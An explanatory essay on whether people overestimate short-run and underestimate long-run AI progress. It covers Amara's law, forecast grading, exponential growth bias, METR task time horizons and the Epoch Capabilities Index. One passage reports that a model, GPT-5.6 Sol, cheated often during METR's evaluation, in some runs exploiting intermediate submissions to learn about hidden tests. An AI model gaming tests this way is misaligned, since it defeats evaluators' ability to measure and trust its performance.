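# Forecasting AI progress over one to three years and over ten years

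## The maxim and how to test it

Amara's law is the saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara (1925–2007), an engineer and longtime president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organization in California (Boing Boing, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP*, 2008). Writers have often applied it to artificial intelligence and, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, to language models, the AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and run such chatbots. If the saying holds for language models, forecasts for the next year or two are mostly too high and those for ten years out are mostly too low.

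The idea is older than Amara's sentence. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* dates that sentence to 1978 and also quotes *Libraries of the Future*, a 1965 book in which the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider called it "a modern maxim" that people overestimate "what can be done in one year" and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked under Amara from 1984, told the science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, that vaguer forms go back to the early 1900s. According to Saffo, Amara thought of the maxim as an observation and a rule of thumb, and was uncomfortable when people called it a law.

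Licklider wrote about what can be done, while Amara wrote about a technology's effect. A program that can prepare a correct tax return changes what can be done as soon as it works, but it has an effect only when accountants and taxpayers use it, which may be years later or never. A forecaster can therefore be right about when the program will first work and badly wrong about when people will use it.

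The versions also disagree about time. Amara gave no numbers. Bill Gates, in a 1996 version that WIST (2023) reprints, said people overestimate change over two years and underestimate it over ten. Ridley thinks people expect too much of an innovation for its first ten years, get it about right at fifteen and expect too little at twenty. Licklider and Gates therefore expect a ten-year forecast to be too low, while Ridley expects it to be too high. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that people had repeatedly overestimated AI and were probably underestimating its long-term prospects, then asked how long the long term is. Without an answer, no evidence can refute the saying, since its defender can always count an overestimate as "short run". Licklider's and Gates's numbers make it testable, with one to three years as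 the short run and ten years as the long run.

The usual examples are weak evidence for the maxim because they are all technologies that eventually did well, which makes early doubters look shortsighted. Brooks cites GPS, which the US military nearly canceled several times in the 1980s and which now guides airliners and synchronizes power grids. Ridley cites steam locomotives and the human genome project. Hyperloop, the plan to send passengers through tubes at very high speed, also had a great deal of early enthusiasm, but every company formed to build it has shut down, so nobody underestimated its long-run effect.

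Still, the two halves of the maxim fit together. A forecaster who projects a straight line that is too steep will overestimate compounding growth at first and underestimate it later, which is Licklider's pattern. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, but the forecaster expects it to grow by 3 a year, the forecast is too high after one year (4 against 2) and after three (10 against 8), then too low after four (13 against 16) and far too low after ten (31 against 1,024). A forecaster who understands that growth compounds, but expects the quantity to triple each year, is somewhat too high after one year (3 against 2) and absurdly too high after ten (59,049 against 1,024). Someone who mistakes the shock of a first conversation with a chatbot for a normal year's progress could make either mistake.

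### Capability, usefulness and wider effects

Forecasts about language models concern at least three things. Capability is what a model can do in a test. Usefulness is how much it helps people in real work. One measure of usefulness is coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Wider effects are changes in revenue, jobs and economic output, and they depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday work and production.

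The gap between capability and usefulness can be mundane. Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law*, a column on the economics behind the saying, describes VideaHealth, a company whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but they chose the product for its colored overlays, which they could show to patients reluctant to have a filling. No test of accuracy would have revealed that appeal. The column attributes both halves of Amara's law to looking at the technology and ignoring the economy around it. Forecasters first miss the procurement rules, training and established routines that slow a product down, and later miss what thousands of firms invent once those obstacles are gone.

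This explanation covers AI's effects but gives no reason to expect overestimates of capability, because a model's test scores don't depend on how quickly organizations buy it. If people overestimate next year's models as well as next year's economy, the error about models must have another cause. Brooks makes a related complaint in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change each have their own time scale, and forecasters switch between them without noticing.

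A single set of forecasts can be too high on one thing and too low on another. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development through 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures, taken together, at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. But revenue at the leading AI companies ran ahead of the scenario, as one of the graders pointed out in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. Revenue is a narrow kind of effect, because customers may pay for a tool long before it raises their output, or even if it never does.

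The 65% is a pace ratio, which is actual progress divided by the progress forecast for the same period. If a forecaster expects a score to climb from 40% to 60% in a year and it reaches 53%, the pace ratio is 13/20, or 0.65. A ratio below 1 means the forecaster overestimated progress, and a ratio above 1 means they underestimated it. Overestimating here means expecting more than happened, or expecting it sooner, whether or not the progress is welcome. A forecaster who dreads powerful AI and expects it too early is therefore "too optimistic" about the pace.

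### Measures and forecasters

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and a model's score is the share it fixes. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from different years are comparable until models solve nearly all the tasks and their scores no longer distinguish them.

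METR, an organization that tests AI models, avoids that ceiling by measuring a model's task time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% completes about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour. The model itself may need only minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA* mentions METR's finding that these horizons double every seven months, and asks whether the real pace might be faster. A seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3 times a year. The forecast horizon is a separate idea and refers to the time between making a forecast and the date it is about.

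A superforecaster is someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments, where most questions concern geopolitics and economics, such as whether a government will fall before June. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, a superforecaster. Such a record is good evidence that someone handles probabilities well, but weaker evidence that they know how fast language models will improve.

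The difference between median and modal forecasts causes more confusion than any of these. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, a post by the AI Futures Project, defines the modal year as the year its forecasters think a milestone is most likely to arrive, and the median date as the date by which they give it a 50% chance of having arrived. The two can be years apart. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and 45% later or never. The modal year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 55%. If the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, a newspaper may report a failed prediction, although the forecaster thought that outcome 80% likely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario aimed to show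 what its authors thought most likely on the main points, and allowed that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. In surveys, "median" often means the middle respondent's answer instead.

### How a forecast can miss

Many public predictions say "X will happen by this date". Such a forecast can fail only by being too early. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations for the period before the year 2000, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. About 45% came true, according to a count cited in a review of old forecasts by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. The simplest interpretation is that Kahn and Wiener were severely overconfident, though the reviewer calls that plausible but not obvious.

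The list could not show an underestimate. An innovation that arrived in 1970 and one that arrived in 1999 both count as hits, even if Kahn and Wiener privately expected the first in 1995. Inventions they failed to imagine aren't on the list. Even if forecasters were unbiased, with dates too early half the time and too late half the time, grading their predictions as deadlines would count half of them as misses, all in the direction of over-optimism. A collection of missed AI deadlines is therefore biased towards the first half of the maxim, whichever cases it contains.

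Skeptics tend to make the opposite kind of forecast, "X will not happen by then", which is wrong only if X happens sooner than they expected. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Ridley quotes this forecast, which covered only seven years, as a large underestimate.

A skeptical forecast of this form can succeed even if it greatly overestimates the pace of progress. Brooks has kept a public scorecard since 2018 and labels many of its entries "NET", for "no earlier than". He predicted people on Mars no earlier than 2032 and a permanent colony there no earlier than 2036. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he now calls both dates "wildly optimistic" and expects to mark both as "not wrong". The same post includes his prediction that electric cars would reach 30%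 of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so that entry is safe too, and would be even if the true date were 2050.

A numerical forecast can be too high or too low. *AI 2027* forecast that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that one of Anthropic's Claude models scored 80% in August and another scored 82% in late September. The forecast was three to five points too high, which the post reasonably calls remarkably close. If a model had reached 90%, the same forecast would have been too low. Because scores can't exceed 100%, a forecast of 85% can be at most 15 points too low, but it can be too high by much more. Forecasts of revenue or task time horizon have no such ceiling.

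A success rate alone doesn't show whether forecasters expected too much or too little. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. By its own count, 33 of the 69 predictions graded so far were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The 23 misses don't by themselves confirm that people expect too much of a single year, because one of them was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, and it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

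A forecast's grade can also depend on its wording. Brooks predicted in 2018 that laboratories would not demonstrate, before 2023, a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into recognizable patterns. ChatGPT came out a month before the deadline. Whether it broke the prediction depends on how much context counts as long-term and on what "easily" means, and people who used the early version could argue for either answer. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, have this problem more than most because forecasters define AGI differently, so a date for AGI is of little use without its definition.

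### What would confirm the maxim

Licklider's maxim holds for language models only if people overestimate progress over one to three years and underestimate it over ten. If they overestimate it over both periods, they expect too much of AI in general, and if they underestimate it over both, they expect too little.

The short-range and long-range forecasts have to come from comparable forecasters. If the one-year forecasts come from heads of AI companies with products to sell, and the ten-year forecasts from a survey of cautious academics, the maxim will appear to hold even if each group has the same bias at every range. The questions also have to match, because opposite errors about next year's productivity figures and benchmark scores in ten years wouldn't show that the time range made the difference. The best test would be to ask the same people, on the same day, to forecast the same quantity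 in one, three and ten years, with separate questions about capability, usefulness and effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* already provides the short-range part of such a test by comparing the answers to a survey about 2025 with what happened that year.

No ten-year forecast about chatbots like ChatGPT has reached its end date yet, and one made in the month of ChatGPT's release won't until November 2032. Brooks's ten-year prediction about language models ends on January 1, 2036, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026). For now, the only ten-year forecasts that can be scored are older ones about AI in general, made by people who had not seen this kind of system.

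## How a first encounter can distort the sense of pace

If people overestimate next year's models, one possible cause is that most people first try a technology long after researchers do, and so see years of improvement in a single day. Slow adoption can't explain such an overestimate.

In August 2025 an anonymous commenter on a programmers' forum described how a first encounter with a technology might distort people's sense of its pace. A technology may improve for years before it is useful, and only researchers notice. When it becomes useful, even if it is still bad, everyone else sees a sudden leap. Other uses become practical soon afterwards, so progress feels fast even if its speed hasn't changed. Later the technology gets better at things it could already do passably, which feels slow, and people infer a slowdown that may not exist. The commenter thought this explained both halves of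 Amara's law, and also why the forum had so many people who overhyped AI and so many who thought it worthless.

Language models did have a hidden period, when few people outside the field had any reason to notice their progress. OpenAI's GPT-1, from 2018, wrote text that a casual reader could hardly tell from the output of much older statistical programs. Researchers valued it because, after a little further training on a particular language task, it often beat programs that specialists had designed for that task alone.

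When people first use a technology that has been improving without their notice, they can perceive years of progress as a single jump in ability. Suppose someone saw GPT-2 in February 2019 and no other language model until ChatGPT in November 2022. They would see 3.75 years of progress in a day. If they mistook it for one year's progress, they would overstate the pace almost fourfold.

OpenAI's release dates made it easy to overestimate the pace of AI progress. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a 2025 newsletter article, ChatGPT's technology was already nearly a year old at its launch. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in May 2020 and InstructGPT, a version that could follow instructions, in January 2022. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT but 34 months after GPT-3. Anyone who learned about AI from the ChatGPT and GPT-4 launches could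 reasonably have concluded that such jumps happen every few months. Companies have since released models almost as soon as they finish training them, so a new launch reveals much less accumulated progress.

The leap in usefulness was real, however. GPT-3 could barely follow an instruction, and a model that can is useful to far more people. The mistake is to treat a one-time change in usefulness as the normal yearly rate at which capability grows.

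In the same forum discussion, people who had used the models for years also disagreed about when the big leap came. Some named GPT-2, others ChatGPT or GPT-4, and others o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several chose the first version that had done something they needed. We would expect this if the threshold account were right, though a few programmers' memories are weak evidence.

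### Steady skill and sudden success

Andy Jones's essay *Horses* (2025) makes the related point that steady progress can overtake a fixed rival suddenly. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years. Over the first 120 years they became nine times better, yet they replaced few horses. Then about 90% of the horses disappeared within a generation. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo rating points a year for 40 years. A grandmaster who once won nine games out of ten against them was losing nine out of ten a decade later.

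The chess figures are slightly inconsistent. Under the standard Elo formula, a player who scores 90% against an opponent is 382 points stronger, so falling from 90% to 10% takes a shift of about 763 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years at that rate, the grandmaster's score would fall from about 81% to 19%, which is still a quick reversal after decades of steady improvement.

A reader in an online discussion of *Horses* objected that its AI figures measure capital spending, whereas its engine and chess figures measure performance. The objection is fair, because companies can spend steadily more on AI while the models improve quickly, slowly or in bursts. The spending figures therefore don't show that AI's abilities have grown steadily.

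The Elo formula is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns a gap in skill into a chance of success. A second illustration applies the same kind of curve to a language model attempting one type of task. If s is the model's skill minus the task's difficulty, its chance of success is p = 1/(1 + e^−s). The model's skill rises by exactly 2 units every year.

| Year | s | Success rate | Gain over the previous year |
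|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | |
| 1 | −4 | 2% | 2 points |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 10 points |
| 6 | 6 | 99.8% | 2 points |

Someone who tries the model in year 1 and again in year 4 will think a useless program has become a good one. Two years later, the same person will think progress has almost stopped, although skill has risen by 2 units every year. The slowdown disappears if they count failures instead. The failure rate falls from 50% in year 3 to 12% in year 4, 2% in year 5 and 0.2% in year 6, shrinking by a factor of between four and seven each year.

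But this curve describes a single type of task. If a person wants help with many tasks of widely varying difficulty, some will become practical every year, and the person may never feel a slowdown. The threshold account therefore works best for people whose requests are all about equally hard. Someone who mostly wants recipes and polite emails may have seen little improvement since 2023, while a programmer, whose tasks range from minutes to months, would have seen a great deal. Obsolete similarly observes that much recent progress has been in programming and mathematics, where people who don't do such work can't easily see it.

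The threshold account also has trouble explaining Amara's law, because it ties the error to when a person makes a forecast rather than to how far ahead they forecast, as the law does. Just after a first encounter, people think progress is faster than it is, so they should overestimate it over both the next year and the next ten. A few years later, when the gains feel small, they should underestimate both. For forecasts made on the same day to fit the law, some other factor would have to lower the long-range ones.

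### The opposite bias

Psychologists have found that people tend to treat compounding growth as if it were closer to a straight line. This exponential growth bias could distort their sense of pace. In the best-known experiment, from 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with one number for each year, and asked them to predict the value five years later. If the series keeps multiplying by about 2.72 each year, the answer is 22,026. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half of that.

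In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) summarize that result with a formula. When the true yearly multiplier is e^b, people extrapolate as if it were αe^(βb), where β is the share of the growth rate they take into account and α is an adjustment that varies considerably between people. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. With β at 0.20 and α at 1, the formula gives a forecast of about 400 for the series above.

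In *Perception of inflation*, Gregory Jones (1984) explained a flaw in the design. Participants saw a few numbers but no rule for generating them. Many different curves fit those numbers, so no continuation was "correct", and a participant who expected the growth to tail off hadn't made a mistake.

In 1983, Gideon Keren told Canadian participants that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 over four years, and that inflation was 70% a year and would stay there. He asked them to predict the price 13 years later. The right answer was about $2,971, but the median answer was $20.70. This is only slightly more than the $19.12 they would have reached by adding the last year's increase of $1.24 thirteen times, as a straight line would. Gregory Jones thought people extrapolate with a gently bending quadratic curve, which gives about $55 here, but even that is more than fifty times too low.

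Keren also tested people in Israel, who had recently lived through high inflation. Their forecasts were higher than the Canadians', but still too low. Experience of fast growth seems to reduce the bias without removing it, so people who have watched language models closely for several years may be less biased than newcomers.

The way growth is presented also matters. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students in Utrecht shrinking series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, for which the value five years later is 3. About a quarter of the students extrapolated these series correctly, and the typical β rose to around 0.6. Forecasters might do better by following a model's falling error rate or price than by following a rising score, though the experiment didn't test forecasts about AI.

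McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, tested the bias over longer periods. They asked 99 students how much money would be in an account after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, given the monthly deposit and the interest rate. For deposits of $400 a month at 10% interest, the median answer for 40 years was $223,000 among students who had to guess and $211,200 among those with a calculator. Both medians were about $2.2 million too low. Most of the students with calculators added up the deposits and then added 10% once. Their typical answer for ten years, $52,800, was about a third too low, but for 40 years it was more than 90% too low. The bias therefore lowers long-range forecasts far more than short-range ones, which is consistent with the second half of Amara's law.

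People make a similar error with household finances outside the laboratory. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American surveys that asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture and paying for it in 12 monthly installments. Respondents estimated the total they would repay and then the interest rate this implied. Someone who says $1,200 might give a rate of 20%, but the true rate is about 35%, because the buyer pays off part of the loan every month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. McKenzie and Liersch report that 98% of respondents gave a rate that was too low. *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2007), which used the 1983 survey, put the share at over 90%. Households with a larger error borrowed more and saved less.

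These answers less clearly measure a failure to understand compounding, because, as McKenzie and Liersch point out, a respondent may instead have forgotten that the debt shrinks each month. The savings experiment is therefore better evidence about compounding, while the surveys show that errors of this general kind are associated with real financial decisions.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* examines the bias during the pandemic. In its first experiment, participants guessed the number of known cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and overall the participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Amara's law describes the same crossing pattern, but these participants were guessing about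 the past five days, not forecasting.

Other experiments suggest that the difficulty is specific to curves. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people underestimated epidemic curves even during the pandemic, most of all on a linear scale. METR's task time horizons grow exponentially, so forecasters who view them on a linear chart risk underestimating their growth too.

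The combined effect of the first-encounter leap and the straight-line habit depends on how a person carries the leap forward. Suppose ability doubles every year and GPT-2 had an ability of 1, which would put ChatGPT, 3.75 years later, at about 13.5. A newcomer who thinks ability grew by 12.5 in a year, and adds 12.5 for each year to come, expects 26 after one year, when the true figure is 27. After ten years the newcomer expects 138 and the true figure is almost 14,000. The two biases nearly cancel at first, so the short-range forecast is not too high. A newcomer who instead thinks ability multiplies by 13.5 every year expects 181 after one year and is far too high from then on. A forecast between these two, such as a curve that starts too steep and bends too little, would produce the pattern in the maxim, with short-range forecasts too high and long-range ones too low. Whether real people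 forecast AI in that way is an empirical question.

### The survey shift after ChatGPT

No study appears to have directly measured how a first encounter with a language model changes a person's forecasts, so the available evidence is indirect. A direct study could ask people for one-year and ten-year forecasts before and after they first used a chatbot, and compare their answers with those of people who had used one for years. It would be hard to run now because so few people have never tried a chatbot.

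AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, ran one survey in the summer of 2022 and another in the fall of 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two. Both surveys asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date moved about 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it had moved by only a year.

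This could be an overreaction to two startling products. The timing fits, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 both came out between 2016 and 2022 and hardly changed the forecast date. Researchers who had been following language models closely would probably have revised their forecasts more gradually. Many respondents worked in other parts of AI, and ChatGPT may well have been some respondents' first encounter with a language model.

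The size of the shift is a reason for doubt. In 2023 the old date was 37 years away and the new one was 24, as if the researchers had decided that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as they had thought. A newcomer who overstated the pace almost fourfold would have cut 37 years to about ten, and answered 2033. The researchers as a group did nothing so drastic, although a few of them might have. (The surveys didn't track the same individuals, so nobody can tell how many changed their minds.)

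The change in forecasts could also have been a late correction. If the 2022 respondents had underestimated how far language models had already come, ChatGPT gave them good reason to change their answers, even if the news felt sudden. If they overreacted instead, the effect should fade as the novelty wears off, and the models should fall short of the raised expectations. Models have kept improving quickly since 2023, which makes a correction more likely, but 2047 is too far away to tell yet whether the new date is right.

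### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5 is a good test case for the last part of the threshold account, in which people infer a slowdown that isn't there. OpenAI released it in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and much of the press took it as a sign that progress was stalling. Obsolete collects some of the headlines. New Scientist wrote of "modest gains", the New Yorker asked whether AI might not get much better, and the Financial Times asked whether it was "hitting a wall". Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong".

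Obsolete's main objection is that people remembered GPT-4 as an advance on much older technology but compared GPT-5 with rival models from the previous few months. By 2025 competitors were releasing improved models almost monthly, so users had already seen most of the progress since GPT-4 before GPT-5 arrived.

A direct comparison with GPT-4, however, shows large improvements. On a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. GPT-4 could handle about 33,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and GPT-5 could handle 400,000. The price of processing a million tokens fell from $37.50 to $3.44. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

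The New Scientist article said that on many benchmarks the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Obsolete asked for examples, its writer named two. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more. On HumanEval, a coding test, the scores were 0%, 67% and 93.4%. On both tests, GPT-4's score left too little room for a second jump as large as the first. GPT-5 still cut the failure rate on HumanEval from 33% to under 7%, which is more like the step from year 4 to year 5 in the logistic example than a stall.

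METR's task time horizons have no such ceiling. At a 50% success rate, GPT-3 could handle programming tasks that take a person nine seconds, GPT-4 five minutes, and GPT-5 two hours and 17 minutes. The horizon therefore grew about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete describes this as a possible relative slowdown but notes that the second gap was five months shorter. Adjusting for that difference removes the slowdown, because the horizon doubled about every 6.7 months in the first period and every 6.1 months in the second.

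A poor choice of comparison was only part of the reason for the disappointment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the model scared him and likened it to an expert with a PhD in any subject. At the launch, OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, ran into technical faults, and didn't make clear which model was answering. Some users would have been annoyed with GPT-5 even if they had remembered GPT-4 perfectly.

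The name GPT-5 also raised expectations. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced o3, a reasoning model that beat the previous best results on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests by more than ten percentage points. Obsolete argues that if OpenAI had called it GPT-5, people would probably have thought it deserved the name.

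## How much language models have improved each year

Many people judged ChatGPT without comparing it to any earlier model, and later compared GPT-5 only to models a few months old. A measure that covers many years on a single scale avoids both problems. Two such measures have long enough records to be useful. METR's task time horizons go back to GPT-2, though they mostly concern programming. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a wide range of tests but has little reliable data from before 2023.

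### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, describes one of the longest, which is to write code that matches payments from different time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

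METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where such times come from. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.

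The AI model then gets six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. Its formula is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve from the earlier example of steady skill and sudden success, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the task has to be shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/k).

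In May 2026 METR added an early preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives the preview a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. These imply a k of about 0.8, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about 43%. If the curve held up to 99% reliability, the horizon there would be about three and a half minutes. That last number is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure.

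A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can differ greatly from one task to another. GPT-5, whose horizon METR first estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third, and its results varied on the rest.

### The trend in time horizons

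*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure and showed that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also considered a curve that levels off, but rejected it because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown one can't estimate the ceiling from the data.

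In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, increasing the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and retested 14 models. The new tasks made recent growth look faster.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
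| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR couldn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the revised figure for the period since 2019 reuses their old results. The speed-up appears with both sets of tasks, but the revision enlarged it by lowering the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 89-day figure also covers only two years and has no confidence interval, so it is the least certain number in the table.

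The newest horizons are uncertain too. For the Mythos preview, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours at 50% success, and from 1.6 to 6.7 hours at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same month, has a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.6 (6.4 hours) but a longer 80% horizon (90 minutes), so which of the two is ahead depends on how much reliability a user needs.

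METR is running out of hard enough tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Small statistical choices also matter more now. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Before the correction, its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours.

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often that METR could not produce a usable time horizon. In some runs the model exploited its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those runs gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Its other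 evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, suggested that the model was not significantly more capable than its best rivals. In October 2026 METR's page still had no horizon for any leading model newer than the Mythos preview, so this measure cannot show whether the pace of improvement changed in the second half of the year.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because new models soon get nearly everything right on old benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore fits many models' scores on many benchmarks together. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. In the simplest form, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). Suppose an early model scores 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one, and a later model scores 60% on the new one. Epoch can then estimate the difference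 in ability between the two models even if nobody ran the later one on the old test.

The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A model that is excellent at one thing and poor at the rest may get a low score.

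Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. The researchers took the 17 models that had set a new record, fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, and chose the bend that gave the closest fit. When they repeated this on resampled data, the speed-up factor had a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1, and the date of the bend ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. We can therefore be fairly confident that progress sped up, but much less confident about how much or exactly when. The study didn't test whether a smoothly accelerating curve would fit as well as a sudden bend.

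In an update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI found a sharper contrast. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, improved by 14 points a year, and non-reasoning models by 6. Part of the difference comes from where the slower trend starts. It begins with GPT-4, so it leaves out the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but includes the following year, when scores barely moved.

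At 5 points per doubling, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. METR's revised figure for the period since 2023 is 131 days. The close match is partly luck, since the conversion is rough and the periods differ, but two measures built in different ways give a similar recent pace.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, held the record on the index in September 2026 with a score of 162.5. The trend line had reached about 165 by then. That gap is within Epoch's 90% prediction range, so it isn't good evidence of a slowdown. But according to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, based partly on the company's own version of the index. METR cautioned that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

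### From GPT-3 to 2026, year by year

The index doesn't include GPT-3, so it can't show how large the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 was. Epoch normally leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few benchmark scores. For the December 2025 study it included models back to December 2021, but GPT-3 came out in May 2020. The nearest substitute is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that could follow instructions, which scored 104.6, compared with 118.6 for GPT-3.5. Their release dates in the data are less than two months apart, so the 14-point gap can't represent a normal pace. InstructGPT's score is also uncertain, and its true value could be anywhere from 80 to 112.

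Time horizon measurements go back further. In METR's original results, which Epoch AI reproduces, the horizon rose from 9 to 36 seconds in the 22 months between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then to more than five minutes in the 12 months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The growth may have been even more uneven, because METR tested a September 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which could well have been better than the original.

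The table below compares the best model available at the end of March each year with the best one a year earlier.

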